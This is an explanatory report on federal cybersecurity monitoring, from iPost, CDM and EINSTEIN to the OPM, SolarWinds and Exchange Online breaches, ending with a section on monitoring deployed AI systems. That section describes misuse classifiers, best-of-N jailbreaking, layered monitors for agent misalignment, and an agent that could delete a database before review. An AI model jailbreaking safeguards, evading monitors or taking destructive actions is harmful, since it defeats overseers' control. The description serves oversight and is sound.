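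3. It divided a site's total by its number of computers, so that a large embassy could be compared with a small consulate.
4. It turned the average into a letter grade from A+ to F−, which local managers and their superiors could see alongside a list of what to fix.

Software vulnerabilities already had public severity ratings from 0 to 10. State worried that two vulnerabilities rated 4 would look as bad as one rated 8, which is far more dangerous, so it cubed each rating and divided by 100:

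points = severity³ ÷ 100

A vulnerability rated 4 then gets 0.64 points, and one rated 8 gets 5.12, or eight times as many.

A computer with one vulnerability rated 10 (10 points), one rated 8 (5.12), a missing critical patch (10) and an unapproved version of a standard program (5) would score about 30. An office full of such computers would at first have received an A+, because State gave that grade for any average up to 40. State admitted that this standard was "hardly laudable", but argued that managers needed to see that they could succeed. In early 2010 it began raising the standard, in six stages, to make each grade three times harder to earn.

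Measured risk fell by 89 per cent in the 12 months to July 2009, and a year later the State Department put the total reduction at 93 per cent. FedTech magazine (2012) published a claim that continuous monitoring had brought "a factor-of-10 reduction of risk".

Managers seem to have used iPost. Of the 40 who answered GAO's survey, 31 looked at it at least once a week, and 24 found its letter grades very or moderately helpful in deciding what to fix first. The sample was not representative, and 33 of the 73 sites GAO approached did not return the questionnaire. State could also redirect effort quickly. After attackers exploited Internet Explorer in a campaign that became public in January 2010, State gave extra weight to a patch missing from 94,200 workstations. GAO concluded that officials were fixing vulnerabilities faster than before iPost, which is good evidence that problems were being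 corrected, a step at which many reviews fail.

### Incomplete scans

GAO also found that iPost scored only Windows computers, leaving out the network's firewalls, databases, and about 5,000 routers and switches. State had started with what its existing tools could measure. The department could not show how far the points reflected the threats it faced or the harm an attack would do.

State was supposed to scan every Windows computer for vulnerabilities every seven days. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010:

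| Share of the site's Windows computers checked | Share of weekly scans |
|---|---|
| All | 7% |
| 80 to 99% | 54% |
| 40 to 79% | about 11% |
| Under 40% | 28% |

Ten of the 15 sites had at least one week in which the scanner checked no computers. Some computers were switched off, and others had network addresses outside the scanner's range. State's summary reports also gave different totals for the computers iPost was monitoring, from about 84,000 to 121,000.

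To discourage missed scans, iPost added 5 points to a computer's score after 15 days without a scan, and 1 more point each week after that. But it eventually deleted the old results for a computer it could no longer scan. The imaginary computer above had about 15 points of vulnerabilities, so its score could have improved after iPost deleted its results.

GAO wanted the State Department to document and test its procedures for checking the data in iPost, its continuous monitoring system. State partly refused, calling more documentation "of questionable value" and saying it was trying to move away from paper compliance. Its objection was reasonable for some of the documents, such as a diagram of iPost's architecture. But someone still had to find out why two reports differed by 37,000 computers, which more frequent scans would not have explained.

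### Why a better score need not mean fewer breaches

A site's risk score could fall without any change to its computers. For example, headquarters had supplied embassies with software that relied on an outdated version of Java, which local staff could not fix. In March 2009 the State Department moved the resulting points from the embassies to the headquarters executive responsible. This was fair to the embassy managers, but it lowered their scores while the old Java stayed on their machines. GAO warned officials not to treat lower scores as proof of lower risk, partly because of transfers like this and partly because State adjusted scores on a curve.

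Even a real reduction in weaknesses may not stop a persistent attacker, who needs only one way in. Suppose half of an agency's computers are open to a certain attack, and repairs cut that share to 5 per cent, a fall of 90 per cent. An attacker who tries 100 computers at random will still almost certainly get into at least one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

With the repairs, an attacker who gives up after ten tries would succeed about 40 per cent of the time, instead of almost always. The repairs therefore help a great deal against casual attackers and much less against a foreign intelligence service, though even that service would get into about five of the 100 computers instead of 50.

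The State Department recorded 2,104 incidents in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first six months of 2010. Incidents involving malicious software rose from about 820 in all of 2008 (39 per cent of the total) to more than 2,500 in those six months (84 per cent). State presented these figures as evidence of a growing threat, which may well be right, though better detection could also have raised the count. The figures show that measured risk and recorded incidents could move in opposite directions, but not that iPost failed.

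### Monthly reports, some of them from spreadsheets

OMB tried to move the whole government in a similar direction in April 2010 with a memorandum, *FY 2010 Reporting Instructions for the Federal Information Security Management Act* (Zients, Kundra and Schmidt, 2010). OMB told agencies to leave behind "a culture of paperwork reports". Agencies would send data from their security tools to a central website called CyberScope, answer questions about their security there, and sit for interviews with government specialists.

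Agencies sent only summaries of subjects such as their hardware, software, outside connections and staff training. An agency whose tools could not supply the data directly could fill in an Excel template and upload it. Such an agency reported monthly rather than yearly, but its staff still had to prepare the report.

Few officials were ready to use CyberScope, the reporting tool for FISMA, the federal information security law. In July 2010, four months before the site became the only way to file, 85 per cent of the federal technology and security chiefs in a survey funded by security vendors had not used it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal CIOs, CISOs struggle with CyberScope FISMA reporting tool*. Monthly reporting was due to begin in January 2011 but apparently started only that October. In *Despite Stiffer Reporting Requirements, Many Agencies Still Slow To Implement Continuous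 Monitoring*, Mike Lloyd of RedSeal Systems, which sold monitoring tools, said the aim was to make reporting too frequent for people to do on paper.

NIST published its main guidance on continuous monitoring, Special Publication 800-137, in September 2011. Under it, an agency should define a strategy, choose what to measure and how often, collect the data, analyse and report them, respond to the findings, and review the strategy. The frequency can differ between controls, so an agency might check its antivirus software daily and its emergency plan once a year.

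Many agencies had trouble with the first steps. For fiscal 2010, GAO reported that two of 24 large agencies had no continuous monitoring programme and 15 had weaknesses in theirs. At nine agencies, key officials did not receive information such as status reports on the results. Three years later, inspectors general found that seven of 24 departments had no documented monitoring policies, eight had no documented strategy, and ten were not assessing controls as their own plans required. The missed assessments are stronger evidence of a problem than the missing documents, since an agency could have used good tools without a written strategy. Patrick Howard, a former security chief at two agencies who by then worked for a monitoring contractor, argued that agencies should sort out their processes before adding tools.

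Some resistance was commercial. Wilson quotes two critics who said federal contractors earned good money reviewing policies and did not want to lose the work. One of the critics worked for a security company that could expect to gain from automation.

### Checking the locks or looking for intruders

Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist known for his work on intrusion detection, thought OMB was monitoring the wrong things. In a 2010 post on his TaoSecurity blog, *Thoughts on New OMB FISMA Memo*, he argued that a monthly report on a modern network is a snapshot, and that "control monitoring is not threat monitoring". A tool can confirm that a computer has its patches and approved settings without looking for signs of a break-in.

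He returned to the argument in 2011 in TaoSecurity's *Why DIARMF, "Continuous Monitoring," and other FISMA-isms Fail*. He wrote that intruders could completely control a computer while a dashboard still showed it as green. He compared the government to a football team that measures its players' height, weight and speed every hour but never looks at the score.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that the government's list of controls includes antivirus software, network monitoring and intrusion detection, so monitoring those controls properly would involve watching for threats. Another thought that agencies had started with settings and patches because they already knew how to check them, and that security monitoring would follow. A third said that a computer that complies with its controls is still vulnerable, but less so.

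The best argument for starting with known vulnerabilities is that attackers use them. In April 2015 US-CERT, the DHS centre that handles federal security incidents, warned that attackers kept exploiting unpatched products from companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Oracle, often through targeted phishing. It estimated that patching could prevent up to 85 per cent of these attacks. The estimate covers only one kind of attack, and patches do little against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

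Bejtlich and his critics can both be right, because closing security holes reduces the number of successful intrusions, while looking for intruders means the successful ones are detected sooner. If patching stops 85 of 100 attacks and nobody watches for the rest, 15 intruders could stay for months. They may well be the most skilled, since they did not depend on an old hole. The federal government faces foreign intelligence services, so it needs both kinds of monitoring, but its new reporting in 2010 mostly measured the closing of holes.

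### How data travel through CDM

DHS launched the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme (CDM) in 2012 to give every civilian agency the tools for continuous monitoring. The State Department's iPost partly inspired its design. DHS arranged contracts through which agencies could buy a standard set of tools, which OMB said in 2014 would eventually provide "near real-time risk information".

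The data pass through four layers:

1. Sensors on the agency's network look for devices, and record their software, settings and known vulnerabilities.
2. Integration software combines the results. It should recognise, for instance, that two tools have found the same laptop, and it compares the laptop's actual state with the state it should be in.
3. A dashboard at the agency shows its staff individual problems, with the worst first.
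4. A federal dashboard gathers data from the agencies, so that officials at CISA, the DHS agency that now runs the programme, can compare them and look for a dangerous weakness across the government.

A mistake in the second layer carries through to both dashboards. If the software counts one laptop twice, the agency may look for a device that doesn't exist. If it merges two laptops into one record, a vulnerable machine can disappear from the dashboards.

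GAO found this kind of problem in August 2020, when it examined CDM at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three had generally installed the tools and said they understood their networks better as a result. But none had an accurate count of its hardware, in part because contractors had not always given each device a unique identifier. The agencies also did not consistently compare settings with federal benchmarks. Three agencies are a small sample, though their difficulties resemble State's conflicting totals ten years earlier.

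An agency without a reliable inventory can't trust most of its other measurements. Suppose an agency has 10,000 computers, CDM detects 8,000 of them, and 7,600 of those have a critical patch. The dashboard shows that 95 per cent are patched. If half of the other 2,000 lack the patch, the true figure is 86 per cent (8,600 of 10,000), and the agency has 1,400 unpatched computers when it thought it had 400.

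CISA tightened the requirements in October 2022. From April 2023, civilian agencies had to search for devices on their networks every seven days, begin scanning them for vulnerabilities every 14 days, and send the results to their CDM dashboards within 72 hours. The AI rules described earlier mostly lack such firm time limits. CISA has also used CDM to supply software that monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour, which partly addresses Bejtlich's objection.

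### EINSTEIN's 29 vulnerabilities out of 489

DHS had been looking for intruders since 2003 through a separate system, EINSTEIN. It compares traffic between civilian agencies and the internet with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. Later versions can also block some malicious email and web addresses. By the end of fiscal 2014, DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the wider programme that includes EINSTEIN.

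GAO's *Information Security* report of January 2016 tested the coverage of EINSTEIN, the DHS intrusion detection system. GAO took 489 vulnerabilities publicly listed in 2014 for five common programs: Adobe Acrobat, Flash, Internet Explorer, Java and Microsoft Office. It checked whether DHS had signatures that would help detect attacks on them. EINSTEIN had some coverage for 29, about 6 per cent. The share ranged from 1.2 per cent for one program to 80 per cent for another.

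The result measures coverage on paper, since GAO did not launch the 489 attacks, and it may overstate that coverage because partial coverage counted. DHS officials accepted the figures but said that EINSTEIN was meant to stop foreign states, not to cover every vulnerability. They said agencies with their own detection systems could probably deal with common flaws. GAO answered that EINSTEIN did not fully cover advanced attackers either. The system had reasonable coverage of eight of 12 such threats and partial coverage of the other four.

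The 6 per cent figure is therefore a poor summary of EINSTEIN's value against its intended targets. But the gap mattered for some agencies, which had no strong detection system of their own and relied on EINSTEIN. Any system that depends entirely on signatures also misses new attacks. DHS officials told GAO that they could not identify an attack on an unknown flaw until someone announced the flaw. NIST recommended combining signatures with methods that flag departures from a baseline of normal traffic, but EINSTEIN did not use those methods.

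DHS had no outcome measure that could settle the argument. It tracked various statistics about EINSTEIN, but GAO found that none gave any insight into the system's value.

### Most agencies missed the logging deadline

To investigate an intrusion, an agency needs logs of what happened before anyone noticed it. After hackers entered several agencies through compromised SolarWinds software, OMB set rules for these logs in August 2021. It defined four levels of logging, from "not effective" to "advanced", and gave agencies two years to reach the highest. Agencies had to keep most types of log readily available for 12 months and in storage for another 18.

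GAO checked 23 large civilian agencies at the end of the two years. Three had reached the advanced level, three had reached the basic level, and the other 17 were still at "not effective". Agencies blamed a lack of staff and the technical difficulty of collecting and storing so much data.

The levels measure whether an agency has the required records, and some of the 17 may have had good logs for their most important systems. But an agency without complete logs could not reliably tell how long an intruder had been inside or what they took, and better scanning for unpatched software would not have supplied that information.

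### FedRAMP 20x replaces narratives with data

The federal government is now trying again with cloud services, including AI services. FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud products before agencies use them, had long relied on lengthy written security plans. FedRAMP (2025) said it had been in crisis. Authorizations were taking one to two years, promised automation had not appeared, and the programme had authorized little more than 350 services in 13 years.

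FedRAMP began piloting a replacement process, FedRAMP 20x, in 2025. A provider shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, relying as far as possible on data that software can read and check automatically. *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*, by Knox Systems, a company that sells help with authorization, gives examples such as login methods that resist phishing. A provider that might have described its login policy in several paragraphs under the old process could instead supply its current settings and keep testing them. FedRAMP (2025) announced that the pilot's second phase added "persistent validation" and a new way for agencies to follow a provider's security after approval.

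The programme had moved beyond the pilot stage by late 2026, but only just:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April to September 2025 | First pilot: 26 complete submissions, 12 initial authorizations for low-risk services |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | Second pilot, for moderate-risk services: 14 qualifying submissions |
| 24 June 2026 | Permanent rules published |
| 31 August 2026 | Applications open for low-risk and moderate-risk services |
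| 2 November 2026 | First full certification of a moderate-risk service announced |
| 1 January 2027 | Rules for maintaining a 20x certification take effect |

The opening date for applications comes from Schellman (2026), the audit firm that Desai runs, and the November milestone comes from FedRAMP's change log (2026). A pilot for the highest-risk services was still a proposal in October. According to Secureframe, a compliance software company, the older process will accept new applications until June 2027, and its existing certificates will last until at least the end of 2028.

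FedRAMP sped up its authorizations in fiscal 2025, completing 144 and clearing its backlog. At most about a dozen of these came from the 20x pilot, so most of the speedup must have come from running the older process faster. No published figures yet compare security incidents at 20x services with those at other services, and a comparison would not be very informative yet because full certifications are only just beginning.

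FedRAMP has, however, run one simple test of behaviour. In September 2025 it tried to send providers an urgent security directive and found that many messages never reached anyone, because providers had neglected the inboxes they had listed. It now sends every provider a test message each quarter. The results are in FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) and a notice that FedRAMP (2026) published in July:

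| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services contacted | 635 | 662 |
| Responded | 80% | 99% |
| Penalty for silence | None yet | Loss of certification |

In March, 80 per cent of services responded and 93 per cent of those responses met the deadline, so about three quarters of all services replied on time. The threat of losing certification probably explains much of the improvement by July. In July, FedRAMP also sent up to four more emails to providers that had not replied and asked their government customers to help. It did not publish how many replies came late. The July figure therefore overstates how many providers an unexpected emergency message would reach in time.

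In the March test, FedRAMP also asked providers whether they had met new requirements for secure settings, and 91 per cent of those who replied said yes. FedRAMP tested the inboxes itself but relied on the providers' own reports about their settings. A fifth of the listed contacts failed to answer, which is a reason to be cautious about the 91 per cent figure.

Bejtlich's objection applies to 20x as well. An indicator can confirm that every employee must log in securely while an intruder uses a session that an employee has already opened. FedRAMP gave AI products priority in the second pilot, and had put ChatGPT on its priority list in September 2025. But certification concerns the security of the service, so it also leaves out most of what users of AI services might care about. For example, a certified version of the claims model could still return every handwritten letter.

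### The Pentagon starts again

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced its own Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025. It replaces the department's version of the Risk Management Framework, the NIST process behind most federal authorizations. Pentagon officials had vowed for months to "blow up" the department's version, according to MeriTalk. The construct divides a system's life into five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. According to ExecutiveGov, its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring, training, and reciprocity, which means that one part of the department accepts another's assessment.

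In the operations phase, dashboards and alerts are supposed to inform decisions on whether a system may keep running. GovCIO Media's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* describes the change as a move away from "snapshot in time" compliance.

The department had similar hopes for the framework it is now replacing. The plan Bejtlich criticised in 2011, an early version of that framework for the military, would have given each control its own update schedule, from daily to yearly, and sent the results to CyberScope. In 2025, officials again promised to replace periodic assessments with continuous monitoring.

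As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have published any results from the new construct, such as how many systems have moved to it, how quickly operators respond to its alerts, or whether they find intruders sooner.

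## Who discovered the major federal breaches?

Yearly audits discovered none of the three major federal breaches whose discovery is well documented. A contractor examining network traffic found the theft at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2015. In 2020 a private security company uncovered the SolarWinds campaign after finding intruders in its own systems. State Department analysts found the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service through an alert they had written. It is much less clear how a fourth breach, of the State Department's email in 2014, was discovered.

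| | OPM, 2014–15 | State Department email, 2014 | SolarWinds, 2020 | Exchange Online, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier audits | Serious weaknesses since 2007; 11 of 47 systems without valid authorization | iPost missed many scans and all non-Windows equipment | No large civilian agency fully managed supplier risks (published after the discovery) | Commerce Department tools missed simulated attacks |
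| Monitoring in place | Central log tool covering about 80% of major systems | iPost, which looked for known weaknesses | EINSTEIN and agencies' own tools, including SolarWinds' product | Detailed mailbox logs at State but not at Commerce |
| Discovered by | A contractor on OPM's security team | Unclear | FireEye, a security company | State Department analysts |
| Detection delay | 11 months from the intruders' foothold | Unclear | Up to 9 months from the tampering | About a month overall; two or three days at State |
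| Repairs afterwards | More smart-card logins, but more lapsed authorizations | Unclear | Emergency directive; removal still under way after six months | Stolen key cancelled; Microsoft promised free detailed logs |

### Years of warnings at OPM

OPM, the federal government's personnel office, also ran background investigations for security clearances at the time. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the intruders took investigation data on 21.5 million people and personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees.

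OPM's auditors had complained about the agency's security for years. In testimony to Congress titled *OPM*, Esser (2015), the official in charge of those audits, traced the first serious finding to fiscal 2007, when the agency lacked basic security policies. Staff responsible for a system's security often had no security training and did the work on top of another full-time job.

The last audit before the discovery was the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014). Of 21 systems due for authorization that year, 11 had missed the deadline and were still running. Two of the 11 hosted over 65 per cent of the systems that OPM operated itself, and two more belonged to the division that ran background investigations. The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down unauthorized systems, but OPM shut down none of them.

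The auditors' warning about smart cards was probably more important than the one about missing authorizations, which got much of the attention afterwards. The intruders got their foothold with a contractor's login credentials, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). Requiring a smart card would have made a stolen password much less useful, and auditors had been asking for that change since 2012, but none of OPM's 47 major applications required one. The committee's Republican majority concluded that basic controls and faster use of new security tools could have "significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated" the theft, as quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016).

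Judged only by the severity of the auditors' findings, OPM might have seemed to be improving. The auditors dropped authorization from their list of concerns in 2012. In their 2014 report, they also moved OPM's security management into a less serious category, mainly because the agency had approved a reorganisation.

The auditors did their fieldwork from April to September 2014, and the intruders copied the background investigations in July and August. The audit tested OPM's safeguards and did not search for intruders. Its report came out on 12 November, too late to protect the investigation data but a month before the intruders took the personnel records.

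### An antivirus file that OPM didn't use

In March 2014 a third party told OPM about an earlier breach. OPM watched that intruder for two months and carried out a plan to expel them on 27 May. During that time, the intruder copied documents describing the systems that held background investigations. OPM also failed to notice a separate foothold, established on 7 May, that the data thieves later used.

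OPM had monitoring tools, but they worked badly. Some vulnerability scans failed because the scanner lacked the right credentials, and OPM did not scan some servers at all. The central log tool collected no data from about a fifth of major systems and too much from the rest. Auditors warned that the resulting backlog of false alarms could delay the response to a real attack.

In December 2014 OPM introduced a tool for decrypting network traffic, according to FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). On 15 April 2015 the security team noticed an unfamiliar certificate on encrypted traffic to opmsecurity.org, a domain OPM did not own. Someone had registered it under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. Brendan Saulsbury, a contractor on the team, traced the traffic to a file disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software. OPM did not use McAfee, so he was certain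 the file was malicious.

A security vendor, CyTech, also claimed the discovery after finding the malware while demonstrating a product at OPM on 21 April. But Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, reported in a May 2016 letter that OPM had found the same malware five or six days earlier. The committee's Republican chairman declined to sign the letter, but the Republican majority's timeline also credits an OPM contractor with raising the alarm.

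Telemetry did reveal these intruders, but only 343 days after they gained a foothold. By then, the investigation data had been gone for about eight months. The intruders appear to have taken fingerprint records from OPM's network around 26 March 2015, about three months after the decryption tool arrived.

OPM then suspended its authorization work while it rebuilt its network. The number of major systems without a valid authorization rose from 11 in 2014 to as many as 23 in 2015, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015*, and Federal News Network reported that 18 still lacked one the following year. OPM tried to catch up with an "authorization sprint", but its auditors found that assessors did not have enough accurate and complete information to judge the risks, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data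 Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017). Some of the new authorizations therefore probably met the requirement only on paper. The auditors also acknowledged that a missing authorization "does not necessarily mean that a system is insecure", as quoted in FedScoop's *OPM still faces information security weaknesses 2 years after breaches*.

### The State Department's email

Hackers broke into the State Department's unclassified email system in 2014, although the department had pioneered continuous monitoring with iPost. At the June 2015 hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), the chairman named State, the Postal Service, the Internal Revenue Service and the White House among the agencies with recent breaches.

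iPost checked for known weaknesses, not for intruders. Without a clear account of how the attackers got in, we can't tell whether they used a weakness that iPost should have found, so this breach doesn't prove that continuous monitoring failed.

### A backdoor in a monitoring product

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a product that many agencies used to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service used it to break into them. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) describes the steps:

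1. The attackers entered SolarWinds' own network and inserted test code into Orion as a dry run.
2. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds later included in its software updates.
3. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update.
4. The attackers chose a much smaller group of customers to spy on.

At least nine federal agencies were in that group. According to the Office of Senator Susan Collins' *Senator Collins Questions Technology Leaders*, they included the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs CDM.

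The usual checks were poorly suited to this attack. An agency that installed updates promptly would have looked good on a dashboard of missing patches, but it would also have installed the backdoor sooner. EINSTEIN relied on signatures of known attacks, and nobody yet knew about this one. Monitoring also carries a risk, because an attacker who controls a tool like Orion can use its access to the whole network.

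FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. Microsoft told several agencies that the attackers had breached their systems, and CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, complained that the "multibillion-dollar U.S. government cybersecurity enterprise" had not detected the campaign. The Washington Times (2021) reported the committee's concern that the government might never have found it on its own.

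Two days after the directive, GAO published an audit of how 23 civilian agencies managed risks from technology suppliers. None had fully adopted seven basic practices, such as a process for reviewing potential suppliers, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020). Nextgov's *GAO Issues ‘Wake-Up Call’ Report on Agencies’ Lax Supply Chain Security Management* (2020) reports that GAO had finished the work several months earlier.

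The auditors had found a relevant weakness, but the seven practices probably would not have stopped the attack. SolarWinds did not know that its updates were compromised, so an agency reviewing the company would have had to find something that SolarWinds had missed.

The government was still removing the attackers from agencies' networks six months after the discovery, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) found that agencies had kept differing amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. OMB's 2021 logging rules addressed that problem.

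### State's "Big Yellow Taxi" alert

Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, lets a user into a mailbox if they present a valid token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. In 2023, hackers linked to China used one of Microsoft's keys to sign their own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Exchange Online let it open government and business mailboxes too.

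The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the government. The hackers reached 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

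State Department analysts relied on MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to mailboxes. They had used it to record which applications normally opened the department's mail and how those applications usually behaved. Their custom rules, including one they called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised an alert when something departed from that baseline.

The team saw anomalies on 15 June and several alerts from its Big Yellow Taxi rule the next day. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. State later told the FBI that intruders had been in its mailboxes from 13 June, which implies that detection took two or three days. Stopping the intruders took longer, and they got into six more State accounts between 21 June and 24 June, when Microsoft cancelled the stolen key.

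State's method relied on a log that Microsoft sold as part of a premium service. State had bought the licence, but few if any of the other victims had, so they could hardly have used the same method. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the detailed logging there, but this recorded only later activity. Microsoft could not supply the earlier data because it had not collected them for customers without the licence.

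Commerce therefore had to investigate with partial records. In Britain, where the victims also lacked the detailed logs, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' devices because Microsoft had at first wrongly suggested that the intruders used tokens stolen from those devices. CISA later re-enacted the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log, so victims with the right licence would have had evidence of the intrusion.

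Even with the log, organisations would still have needed someone to analyse it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. After criticism from lawmakers, Microsoft said in July 2023 that it would offer the enhanced logging free, according to CIO Dive. This makes the data available to more customers, but they still need their own analysts to review it.

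Microsoft could have prevented the attack with a much simpler check. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped after an outage that year. It had no automatic alert for old keys. A program that checked the age of every key daily would have flagged this one, and so would a yearly auditor with a list of active keys. The Board called the intrusion preventable, although by March 2024 Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The Board also recommended that the government be able to order special FedRAMP reviews of cloud services after especially serious events.

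Auditors had found problems at Commerce too. In March 2023, the department's Office of Inspector General reported in *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023) that the security centre serving the Secretary's office had not properly configured its tools to detect simulated attacks. Real intruders entered Commerce's mailboxes on 6 June. Better configuration might not have revealed them, because Commerce lacked the log that recorded their activity.

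### Early estimates of the delay were too short

Investigators usually learn that an intrusion began earlier than they first thought. In three cases the official dates moved:

| Intrusion | First estimate of start | Later estimate | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM data theft | May 2014 | December 2013 | 11 to 16 months |
| SolarWinds' own network | September 2019 | January 2019 | 14 to 22 months |
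| Commerce mailboxes | 21 June 2023 | 6 June 2023 | 2 to 17 days |

The OPM date changed because the House investigation found earlier signs of the attackers' activity, which may have been only preparation. In the Commerce case, Microsoft later supplied more complete logs.

Microsoft dated the start of the Exchange Online campaign to 15 May 2023, almost exactly 30 days before the State Department noticed it. The Board heard that the campaign could have started earlier, since Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. Short log retention can therefore make detection appear faster than it was.

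### Warnings, detections and misses

OPM is the clearest example of an agency failing to fix weaknesses that auditors had found. Besides recommending smart cards, the auditors had recommended since 2008 that OPM test every system's safeguards once a year, but in 2014 it adequately tested only 37 of 47 systems.

Almost every agency had a bad audit, so a breach at a badly rated agency doesn't show that bad audits predict breaches. In fiscal 2015, 21 of the 24 large agencies were rated poorly on continuous monitoring. Hackers who picked one of the 24 at random would have had about an 88 per cent chance of hitting a poorly rated agency. All 23 agencies in GAO's supply-chain audit fell short, so nobody could have used the result to predict which of them the SolarWinds attackers would enter.

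Staff used telemetry to find the intruders at OPM in 2015 and at State in 2023. In both cases, they knew their systems well enough to recognise something that didn't belong. State detected its breach much faster, probably because its analysts had spent three years learning to spot unusual mailbox access and had detection rules in place before the attack. OPM got its decryption tool only after the largest theft.

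Audits and the agencies' own monitoring missed the SolarWinds backdoor, the intruders at Commerce, and the earlier OPM breach discovered in March 2014. In each case, an outside organisation told the agency about the breach. Microsoft and FireEye could see attacks on their own systems or on many customers at once, an advantage a single agency doesn't have.

These famous breaches are a selected sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often audits or monitoring succeed. If an agency repairs a weakness after an audit and keeps attackers out, there is no breach to investigate. An intrusion that an analyst stops within an hour rarely leads to a congressional hearing, and undiscovered intrusions are missing altogether. The most recent of the four cases is from 2023, so the sample provides little evidence about tools that agencies have bought since.

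Simulated attacks like those at Commerce avoid much of this problem, because the testers know how many attacks they made and when each began.

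## How is a deployed AI system monitored, and what stays out of view?

A monitoring system records what an AI system does, uses software to pick out a small part of that record, and passes it to people who can act. When a failure goes unnoticed, it is usually because nobody recorded the relevant data or because the software can't tell the failure from a normal result. Rare harm among millions of conversations is especially hard to monitor, since even an accurate monitor produces far more false alerts than true ones.

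### One claim's path through the monitors

Suppose that, the day after the vendor's March update, the benefits agency handles a claim with a doctor's handwritten letter attached. Suppose also that the vendor built its product on a language model from a large AI company.

1. **Logging.** The agency's software records the claim number, the type of attachment and the queue that the model chose. The vendor's servers record the model version and the text sent to the model.
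2. **Automated classification.** A program at the agency labels the claim "handwritten evidence, returned as incomplete". At the AI company, a separate program checks the same text for signs of misuse and finds none.
3. **Sampling.** The agency picks one claim in 100 at random for a caseworker to sort again without seeing the model's answer. It doesn't pick this one.
4. **Alert.** That evening the number of returned claims passes a limit that the agency set in advance, and the claims manager gets a message.
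5. **Human review.** The manager opens 20 of the day's returned claims and finds that many were complete but had handwritten letters.
6. **Response.** The manager stops the model from returning such claims, sends the day's cases to caseworkers, and asks the vendor what changed.

The claim showed no sign of misuse, so the misuse check did not flag it, and the random sample did not include it. The failure showed up only in a daily total. If the agency had not logged the type of attachment, the manager would still have seen the total rise but would have taken longer to find out why.

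AI companies look for misuse in similar ways. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of its model Claude, that each check ongoing conversations for one type of harm. If a classifier flags a likely request for malware, the system can steer Claude's answer with added instructions or, in a few cases, stop it entirely. Staff can later warn the user or close the account. An older Anthropic statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, adds that people review cases to audit the automated systems and to decide unclear cases.

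Some misuse cannot be detected from any single request. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions and then analyse each account's summaries.

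Companies also monitor the AI agents that their own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a layered system that starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. A reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people handle the response. Layering lets a company run lightweight checks on most of its traffic and keep more intensive ones for the few cases that look suspicious.

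According to IT Brief Australia, an OpenAI monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed agents' work within 30 minutes after they finished. That is much faster than a yearly audit, but an agent could delete a database in far less time.

### Measuring drift

The limit in step 4 comes from simple statistics. Suppose the agency handles 1,000 claims a day and the model normally returns 8 per cent of them. The daily number will vary by chance, so the agency might set its limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

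80 ± 3 × √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 80 ± 26

Any count from 55 to 105 is then normal. Suppose 50 claims a day include a handwritten letter, and the model used to return five of these but now returns all 50. The expected total rises from 80 to 125, which would almost certainly trigger an alert on the first day.

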